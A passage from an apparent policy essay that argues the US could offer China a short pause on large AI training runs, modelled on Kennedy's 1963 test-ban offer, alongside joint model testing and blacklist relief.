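Small steps can also make a government complacent. In 1963 America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, public pressure eased, and the superpowers went on testing underground. A treaty against all tests took another 33 years.

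The best steps are those a halt would need anyway. A register of chips or advance notice of training runs would save time later, whereas cooperation on weather forecasts would not. Joint testing could begin with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, since both countries can already download it and neither would have to reveal secrets. Agreement between the two sets of testers' published lists of dangerous abilities would be a good sign.

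Nothing forces a government to choose one approach. Washington could propose a halt and, if Beijing refused, carry on with the smaller steps.

### An American offer

Washington has not tried this. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Nobody has described these guardrails, so Chinese officials have nothing specific to accept or reject.

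A specific American offer might also do more than another warning to persuade rival governments that Americans believe superintelligence is dangerous. A government using safety as a pretext would not volunteer to stop its own companies. John F. Kennedy made a similar offer on 10 June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not either. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty eight weeks later. The treaty was easier to agree on because it still allowed underground tests, whereas a halt to AI development would leave no similar alternative.

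An American president could copy Kennedy on a small scale by announcing that American companies would start no larger training runs for 60 days, and that the pause would be extended if China joined it. The president would need the companies' consent or a new law. If China carried on, America might lose about two months of its three-month lead in public models. That would be a large loss, but the pause would test China's intentions better than anything either government has tried.

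Washington could add something that China has asked for. Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference in July complained more about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The goodwill gesture they requested most was the removal of Chinese companies from the American blacklist, which they said would require little of Washington and be highly symbolic for Beijing. Congress might see it as a bigger concession, but it would be easier to reverse than a shipment of advanced chips, because Washington could relist a company if Beijing broke its side of the bargain.
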